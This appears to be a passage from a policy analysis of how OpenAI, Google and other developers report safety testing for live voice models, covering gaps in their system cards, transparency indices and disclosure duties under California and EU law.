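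StepFun, a Chinese developer, tests its Step-Audio models on judging a speaker's age and gender from sound, and treats a higher score as better. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o required the model to hedge some guesses about speakers and refuse to make others. The two developers disagree about whether a speech model should make such judgments about the person speaking.

These papers can help readers assess the risk, provided those readers treat the scores as evidence of potential misuse as well as quality. If a model has no restriction on whose voice it may copy, a high similarity score also measures how useful the model would be to a fraudster.

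Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3-Omni likewise concentrates on design and benchmark results. In Google's March card, Qwen3-Omni scores 24.3% on the instruction-following test that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live led with 36.1%, and a StepFun model leads the reasoning test with 97.0%. Outside firms thus run shared capability tests that compare American and Chinese live voice models. Researchers have also built several shared safety tests, but none of the OpenAI or Google voice cards in the table reports results from one.

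Kyutai is the main exception among open-weight developers. It tested whether Moshi keeps to its own voice and reported that its attempt at watermarking failed. Kyutai had less to lose than OpenAI from a poor result. But it is a small laboratory, and it published these results in 2024 for a model it was giving away, so larger companies can't easily claim that such tests are too difficult.

### Do the reasons for short documents hold up?

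Google's model cards imply that models with a shared base don't need separate documents. That is reasonable for hardware and most of the training data, but not for safety. When Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, safety improved by 10.4 points on text questions but got slightly worse on questions with images. Since safety can improve with one kind of input and decline with another, text results can't substitute for speech results.

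OpenAI found that GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from text to clearly spoken requests. But it learned this by running spoken tests, and it couldn't have learned from text tests whether the model would imitate a user's voice.

The second reason is that an exact description of how a tester got a model to copy a voice would give fraudsters instructions. Meta withheld its Voicebox speech model in 2023 because of the risk of misuse, but it still published a paper about the model and described a classifier that could detect its output. The danger came mainly from the model, not the published information. Developers could likewise leave out the prompts and publish the success rate, the number of attempts and the languages tested, which would give an attacker little help.

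A third possible reason is that developers release new models often. OpenAI brought GPT-Live-1.1 to ChatGPT 99 days after GPT-Live, and Google released three generations of audio models between March and September. A team on that schedule can't repeat four months of external red teaming for every version.

OpenAI repeats automated tests for its text models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model GPT-6.1 Terra, has more than 20 headings, including safety for users under 18, resistance to hidden instructions, and hallucinations. OpenAI published it on 26 October and updated another text model's card three days later. The GPT-Live card has five sections and no separate scores for young users, even though OpenAI had red teamers work on "child-coded voice".

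The pace of model releases therefore doesn't explain why a voice card omits earlier experiments, though it might explain a lack of new ones. Both companies also rerun capability benchmarks when they release a model. Repeating the same safety tests matters more when models change quickly, because developers can't otherwise tell whether an upgrade has made something worse.

A simpler explanation is that developers leave out safety figures because those figures mostly attract criticism, while good capability scores help sell a model. No document proves this. It would fit GPT-Realtime-2's launch post and Google's March card, but it fits the GPT-Live card less well, because OpenAI published a decline in emotional reliance there.

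### Independent transparency ratings

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scored 13 companies on their general openness using 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM received 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each received 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and companies, which may explain part of the drop.

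According to the index, companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. The GPT-Live card fits that last finding, since it gives no real-world rates.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on safety practices more broadly. In its index from the end of 2025, no company scored above a C+.

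Readers can learn little about voice from either rating. The Stanford index scores a company mainly on its flagship model, which is usually a text model, so OpenAI could publish nothing about GPT-Live's voice and keep the same score. A company could also rank well by disclosing its energy use and data sources, even if it disclosed nothing about speaker identification. A voice version of the index would need its own indicators, such as whether the developer reports how often its model uses an unapproved voice.

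### What the law makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially change an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must state the languages and forms of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers can put this information in a system card.

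Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or an AI that escapes control. A voice model that gives a thousand callers bad advice about their medication would probably not qualify, because each call is a separate incident.

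The law therefore requires developers to disclose that a model can speak, but not how often it speaks in the wrong voice. It may not apply to some voice models. Neither the GPT-Live card nor Google's March card states how much computing power went into training, so outsiders can't check whether those models cross the threshold.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is separate from the code on marking AI-generated content. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

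Most of what the code requires isn't public. Developers prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but the code only encourages them to publish it. Developers of the most capable models also send safety reports to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society.

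The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could include a voice assistant that shifts the opinions of millions of users, so the code covers persuasion in a way that SB 53 doesn't. Copying a voice or identifying a single speaker would be hard to fit into any of the four. Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic speech and tell people about it, but doesn't require them to publish test results.

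California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, comes closest to requiring a useful figure on voice assistants. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will post the data online. If ChatGPT Voice or Gemini Live counts as a companion chatbot, the public will get a figure that neither OpenAI nor Google has put in a voice card. However, that figure will leave out calls in which the assistant failed to recognize a crisis.
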